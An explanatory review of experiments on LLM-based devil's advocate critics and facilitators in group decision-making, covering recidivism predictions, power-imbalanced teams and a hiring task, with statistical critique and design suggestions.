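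The experiment had 350 online participants in 120 groups, which began with three members each. For each of eight criminal defendants, the members read a short profile and separately predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. They then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and made the group's decision by majority vote.

The researchers trained RiskComp on real court records but deliberately left out Black defendants with fewer than ten prior non-juvenile crimes. In tests, it was correct for about 66% of all defendants and 48% of the excluded type. On the cases chosen for the experiment, it was correct for 37.5% of the excluded type and 62.5% of other defendants. Each group of participants judged two defendants of the excluded type and six others, so the AI was right about 56% of the time. Participants had reason to expect better, because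 it had been right on six of eight practice cases, none of which involved the excluded type.

The critic ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and appeared in the chat as a red skull. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the one that most members had made at first. A static version posted three critiques of under 20 words each at the start and then stayed silent. An interactive version took up to three steps after every message from a member:

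1. It classified the message as analysis of the case, a question or neither, and continued only if the message was analysis.
2. It checked whether the analysis supported the position it was meant to oppose, and stayed silent if not.
3. It read the discussion so far and wrote one or two sentences challenging the member's reasoning.

The interactive critic of the RiskComp AI replied only to group members whose reasoning agreed with the AI.

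Different groups judged different defendants, some harder than others, so Chiang and colleagues compared each group's result with those of other groups on the same case:

standardized score = (group's result − average result on that case) / standard deviation of results on that case.

They averaged these scores over each group's cases and compared each critic with no critic.

| Critic | Groups | Clearest difference from groups without a critic |
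|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Static, against the AI | 28 | Followed right advice more (0.200, p = 0.062) |
| Interactive, against the AI | 28 | More accurate (0.135, p = 0.047) |
| Static, against the majority | 23 | None significant |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None significant |

Only the interactive critic that challenged the AI raised accuracy significantly. Its coefficient of 0.135 is a gain of at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct case in every eight, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result is at most about 0.5.

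Critics are usually set against an AI to stop people from following its wrong advice, but no critic significantly reduced how often groups did so. The static critic of the AI seemed to make groups follow the AI's correct advice more often, whereas individuals facing a critic tend to reject more good advice. Perhaps weak objections reassured people that the advice was sound, but the result could also be due to chance.

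The critics did not reliably help with unfamiliar defendants, where the groups most needed help. The interactive critic's gain came mainly from familiar cases (0.122, p = 0.069). The static critic's apparent effect on following correct advice came mainly from unfamiliar cases, but the confidence interval included zero (estimate 0.619, 95% CI −0.077 to 1.315). Each group saw two unfamiliar cases drawn at random from a pool of eight, and the AI's advice was correct for three of the eight. About 36% of groups would therefore be expected to have no unfamiliar case with correct advice.

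### A small gain among many comparisons

A p-value of 0.047 would be modest evidence even from a single planned test. The main analysis ran 12 tests, comparing each of four critics with no critic on three measures. If no critic had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. Still, a standard correction for the four accuracy comparisons alone would require a p-value below 0.0125. Chiang and colleagues then repeated all 12 tests separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

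The experiment also doesn't establish that opposing the AI works better than opposing the majority. In the direct comparison, groups whose critic opposed the AI were somewhat more accurate, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.064). The critics of the majority were also tested in fewer groups, which made an effect harder to detect. If results varied as much in those groups as in the others, the successful critic's coefficient of 0.135 would not have been significant in either condition, since the static version would have needed about 0.14 and the interactive version about 0.15.

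Chiang and colleagues did not ask why people dropped out, so they can't say whether a critic drove any of them away. Their results cover only the people who stayed to the end.

The critic used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, and this showed in the chats. It repeated arguments and asked about facts that the profiles did not contain. Its three steps took time, so some replies arrived after the conversation had moved on. It also helped, for example by pointing out that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile and by inviting particular members to give their views. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so the experiment may understate what a critic can now do.

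With a more accurate recommender, however, the critic would have to reduce over-reliance by more to offset the same rise in under-reliance. RiskComp was wrong so often that a 1.3-point fall in over-reliance was enough to offset each added point of under-reliance.

### The best groups felt the worst

Groups with the interactive critic of the AI were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, averaging 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for groups with the static critic of the AI. They also rated information from other members as less useful than groups without a critic did, at 3.82 compared with 4.41.

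Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. These groups wrote about 198 more words than groups without a critic, a much clearer difference (p < 0.001) than the one in accuracy. Members may instead have thought less of their reasoning because the critic exposed its weaknesses. Either way, a team that judged the critic by asking members how well they had done would have dropped the version whose groups were most accurate. Members rated the interactive critics higher than the static ones for quality and collaboration, so they did not simply dislike the interactive ones.

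### Real and assigned dissent

Chiang and colleagues cite research on human groups to explain why opposing the majority had so little effect. In that research, a person assigned to disagree has less influence than one who sincerely disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by keeping the arguments the same and changing only what people believed about the person making them.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. The researchers had written all the messages in advance. Some participants believed that the dissenter held the opposing view, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue for it. The participants then listed their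 thoughts, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that a devil's advocate in an earlier comparison seemed to make people reinforce their first opinion instead of exploring others. Their own experiment compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The authentic dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people produced.

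The most relevant case for AI is the devil's advocate who sincerely held the assigned position. Being asked to object was apparently enough to weaken the effect of that person's dissent. An AI with independent grounds for disagreeing might also have less effect if its designers introduced it as a devil's advocate.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) also found that real disagreement countered one-sided information search better than a devil's advocate did. The experiment varied the two separately, so some groups had both a real minority and a devil's advocate. Part of the effect was explained by confidence, which suggests that the lower self-ratings in Chiang and colleagues' best groups might be part of how a critic works and not just a side effect. Unlike Nemeth's design, this one did not hold the arguments constant, so the real minorities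 may have had better arguments.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes two separate benefits of dissent. First, a majority draws its power from being unanimous, so a single challenge frees other people to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. Second, a person who truly disagrees stimulates others to think, which she says a person playing a role does not do in the same way.

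An AI critic might make dissent easier because it has no standing in the group to lose. It can object to a boss without risk, and no colleague has to take on an unpopular job. But the members of Chiang and colleagues' groups knew from the start that a devil's advocate would join them. That knowledge gives listeners a reason to discount the dissent, whether it comes from a person or a model.

To avoid this, a second model could judge the case first and object only if it reaches a different conclusion, as the dissenting model did in the hotel review experiment. Its objections would then at least depend on the case. To test whether groups take such dissent more seriously, researchers could repeat Nemeth's design with identical objections attributed to an AI told to object, an AI that reached a different conclusion, or a person who reached a different conclusion.

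### When one member has less power

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied groups in which disagreeing carries a risk. Its 48 participants worked in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could award the junior a bonus. The seniors' instructions stressed the company's stability, while the junior's called for ambitious choices. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire, with a safe option, a bold one and a compromise for each decision.

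Each group made one decision without AI and one with a critic based on GPT-4o. About every eight messages, the critic acknowledged the group's emerging consensus and then gently argued against it. On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction rose from 3.92 to 4.68 for the process and from 4.08 to 4.96 for the outcome. Seniors' satisfaction also rose, but by less. Psychological safety, the sense that one can disagree without being punished for it, did not change significantly for either role, although the paper's conclusion describes the psychological safety results as promising.

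*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a junior member of the group sends the AI critic a private message, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. The researchers expected this to make junior members feel safer. The AI also posts its own objections, so that senior members can't tell whether a particular message came from a person.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on 96 people in 24 groups. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. With AI, 12 groups had counterarguments alone, and 12 also had the private channel, which only the junior knew about. The table shows the estimated change in juniors' ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with having no AI.

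| Juniors' rating | AI counterarguments | Relayed messages as well |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 | −1.40* |
| Feeling marginalized | −0.53* | +0.96* |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | +1.17* | −0.63* |
| Overall experience of the process | +0.89* | −1.08* |
| Influence on the decision | +0.43 | −1.24* |
| Mental demand | −0.24 | +0.81* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change before correction for multiple comparisons.

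The relayed messages had the opposite of their intended effect. Seniors admitted to ignoring the AI, and one explained that its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. This did juniors no harm when the AI was making an ordinary counterargument, but a junior whose relayed message was ignored watched the group dismiss their own opinion and could not defend it without giving up their anonymity. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn before the group saw their point.

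Nemeth's work suggests another reason for the failure. The junior really disagreed, which made them the kind of dissenter who influences groups most, but the system presented their opinion as the output of a machine whose job was to object.

The harm to juniors appears in several related ratings, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one question, but the data come from only 12 juniors. The 12 groups that received counterarguments appear to be the same in the 2025 and 2026 papers. In both, the juniors' psychological safety has the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15), and two interview remarks recur in nearly the same words. The 2026 result for counterarguments is therefore probably a reanalysis of the 2025 data, so the two papers provide less support for the benefit of counterarguments than two independent studies would.

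Neither design gave the junior much power over the decision. Across the 2026 experiment, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The tasks had no correct answers, so this doesn't show that the groups chose badly, and neither paper can show that a critic improved a decision. Juniors who had the counterarguments were happier with outcomes that mostly went against them. That could reflect a fairer discussion, or it could mean that a critic makes people feel heard without changing anything. A manager who looked only at satisfaction would not be able to tell which.

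Lee and colleagues report that relayed messages increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed about 130 more characters, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### A critic as part of a facilitator

The largest reported gain in group accuracy comes from a system that only sometimes acts as a critic. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others did not.

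Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. But the researchers divided the information so that A looked best to one member, B to another and C to the third. To be sure that A was best, members had to tell each other what they knew. A group succeeded only if all three voted for A.

A third of the groups had no AI facilitator, a third shared one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. The facilitator could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It learned the candidates' ratings only when members revealed them.

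The system timed its messages more carefully than in the earlier experiments. When a new message appeared, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help then. The score for devil's advocacy rose if members agreed quickly without objections and fell if they were already disagreeing, had only just started or had recently heard from the devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, the system drafted that intervention's message, but it discarded the draft and started again if anyone had posted in the meantime. As devil's advocate, it named the group's favorite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for it in fewer than 75 words.

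Groups succeeded 32.6% of the time without help and 56.5% of the time with either kind of facilitator. Pooling the two kinds gives an odds ratio of 2.69 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 5.64, p = 0.009). This is stronger evidence than the 2024 accuracy result, and the model is newer.

Every facilitator combined the devil's advocate role with other roles, so this result is not evidence for the devil's advocate itself. Summaries reached almost every participant in the facilitated groups. The devil's advocate reached 56% of participants with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one, while prompts to quiet members reached 22% and 59%, respectively. The two kinds of facilitator did equally well despite these differences, but they differed in too many other ways for this to show that the devil's advocate was useless.

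Comparing groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that did not would also be misleading, because the system introduced it when members agreed too quickly, so the groups already differed.

Córdova and colleagues report that facilitated groups were more likely to vote unanimously, with odds ratios of 4.11 for private facilitators and 4.75 for shared ones. With 46 groups in each condition, those ratios and their confidence intervals fit the following counts.

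| Facilitator | Unanimous groups | Unanimous for the right candidate | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 46 | 15 | 65% |
| Private | 37 of 46 | 26 | 70% |
| Shared | 38 of 46 | 26 | 68% |

Groups with a facilitator agreed far more often than groups without one, but were only slightly more likely to be right when they agreed. Most of the additional agreement was on the right candidate, so the facilitator did more than hurry people into a vote. But part of the measured gain depends on requiring all three members to agree. Some of the 23 split groups without a facilitator may have voted two to one for A, which would have counted as a success under majority rule.

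Greater agreement would be a surprising effect of a devil's advocate, which was meant to stop groups from agreeing too soon. Summaries that put everyone's facts in one place seem a more likely cause, although answering an objection could also bring a group closer to agreement.

The task also gave a critic less to do than many real meetings would, because the members began with information that favored different candidates and so the groups already had some real dissent. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues examined such differences in 135 groups with a similar hiring task and describe dissent as helping groups decide well. A critic might matter more when everyone starts out favoring the same wrong candidate, which Córdova and colleagues suggest as a harder test.

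Random assignment would be a straightforward way to separate the critic's effect from that of fast agreement. When the system first determines that a group needs a devil's advocate, it could randomly either send the message or stay silent for the rest of the discussion. Both sets of groups would then have agreed equally fast, but only one would have received the critic's message. However, the test would need about 400 such groups in each set to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain of 10 percentage points.

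### Choosing whom to oppose

The experiments don't settle whether a critic should oppose the AI or the majority, but a team can learn a lot about this from its own past decisions if it recorded how members voted before they saw the AI's advice. On yes-or-no questions, the choice matters only when the majority and the AI disagree, and the better option then depends on which of them is usually right.

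Suppose a team has 200 past cases with known outcomes. The majority and the AI disagreed on 50 of them, and the AI was right on 32 of those. A critic of the AI would have argued for the wrong answer 32 times and a critic of the majority 18 times, so this team should have its critic challenge the majority. In the other 150 cases, either critic would have attacked the shared answer. If that answer was right 135 times, the critic would have argued against a correct answer 90% of the time. In that case, the critic should not object when the group and the AI agree, unless there is a specific reason to doubt their answer.

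A critic that always opposes the majority has to change its position whenever the majority does. Seniors in the 2026 experiment noticed that the AI's stance shifted with the group's, which made the AI less credible to them. Fixing the critic's position at the first vote would avoid this problem, but the critic would then not challenge a new majority.

### What the critic should know

Without information about the AI's weak spots, a critic has no specific reason to doubt its predictions. Chiang and colleagues gave their critic RiskComp's prediction but no information about how RiskComp was trained. In one group, the static critic asked a good question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but neither the critic nor the group had the figures needed to answer it.

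A better-informed critic could have pointed out that RiskComp's training data included no Black defendants with fewer than ten prior crimes, and that RiskComp was right about only 48% of such defendants. It could also have raised that objection only in the cases it applied to. General doubt about RiskComp would have helped with the two unfamiliar defendants, where it was usually wrong, but hurt with the six familiar ones, where it was usually right.

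Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the critic about the training data, but nobody has tested this in groups. Any test should compare the critic with a plain warning shown on the same cases, because the team wouldn't need a language model if the warning worked as well.

A critic can also be useful if it is told who is likely to have the missing facts. The shared facilitator in the hiring experiment was told which attributes each member could see, but not how the candidates were rated. It could therefore direct questions about teaching or funding to the right person without steering the group towards a candidate.

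### When to speak

There is little direct evidence about when a critic should speak. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, groups were not significantly more accurate when the critic spoke throughout than when it spoke once at the start. Speaking throughout may have reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.063). The case for better timing comes mostly from participants' complaints about late, repeated or irrelevant messages.

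As in a test with individuals, members should give their own first opinions before the critic speaks. After that, quick agreement is a better cue for the critic to speak than a fixed number of messages. Lee and colleagues propose that the critic ask a question when members keep agreeing without adding evidence, or shortly before a vote. For example, it could ask which risk would grow under the favored option and how the group would manage it. Checking for new messages before posting, as the hiring facilitator did, is an easy way to avoid answering a point the group has already moved past.

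A critic's messages should normally go to everyone in the group. In the hiring experiment, participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that the private version gave each member different information. The two did not differ significantly on the eighth question, which asked whether the facilitator raised useful alternatives or counterarguments. Accuracy was the same for both.

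### Noticing when the group has stopped listening

People can quickly tune out a critic. A senior in Lee and colleagues' 2025 experiment found the critic useful as a trigger at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. In Chiang and colleagues' chats, members of one group decided to "Let the devil dance by its own" after the critic repeated itself. Another participant, annoyed by a request to look beyond a defendant's 19 prior crimes, replied that there was "no time to rethink".

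Jokes and complaints like these are the easiest signs to spot. Silence is more common in busy chats and easier to miss, so it helps to count replies:

uptake = objections that get a reply about their content / all objections.

Comparing how often members take up the critic's points in the first and second halves of a discussion shows whether attention is fading. Other signs are that members continue talking without responding to the critic, or vote after an objection without anyone adding a fact or a reason. The length of the discussion is a poor guide because a group can argue at length with a critic that is only a nuisance.

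A group should ignore poor objections, so low uptake isn't always bad. On cases with known outcomes, a team can separate the objections that supported the right answer from those that supported the wrong one. If members answer the first kind and skip the second, they are using the critic well. If they skip both equally, they have stopped listening, and the critic should raise objections less often or raise new ones.

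Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to write a short reply or update a rating after an objection, before the group can vote. They have not tested this, and people may learn to type a few empty words to get past it. It would be most worth trying in groups where one member depends on the others' goodwill, because junior members in their experiment said that when the group passed over the AI's counterpoints, they felt there was less room for their own concerns.
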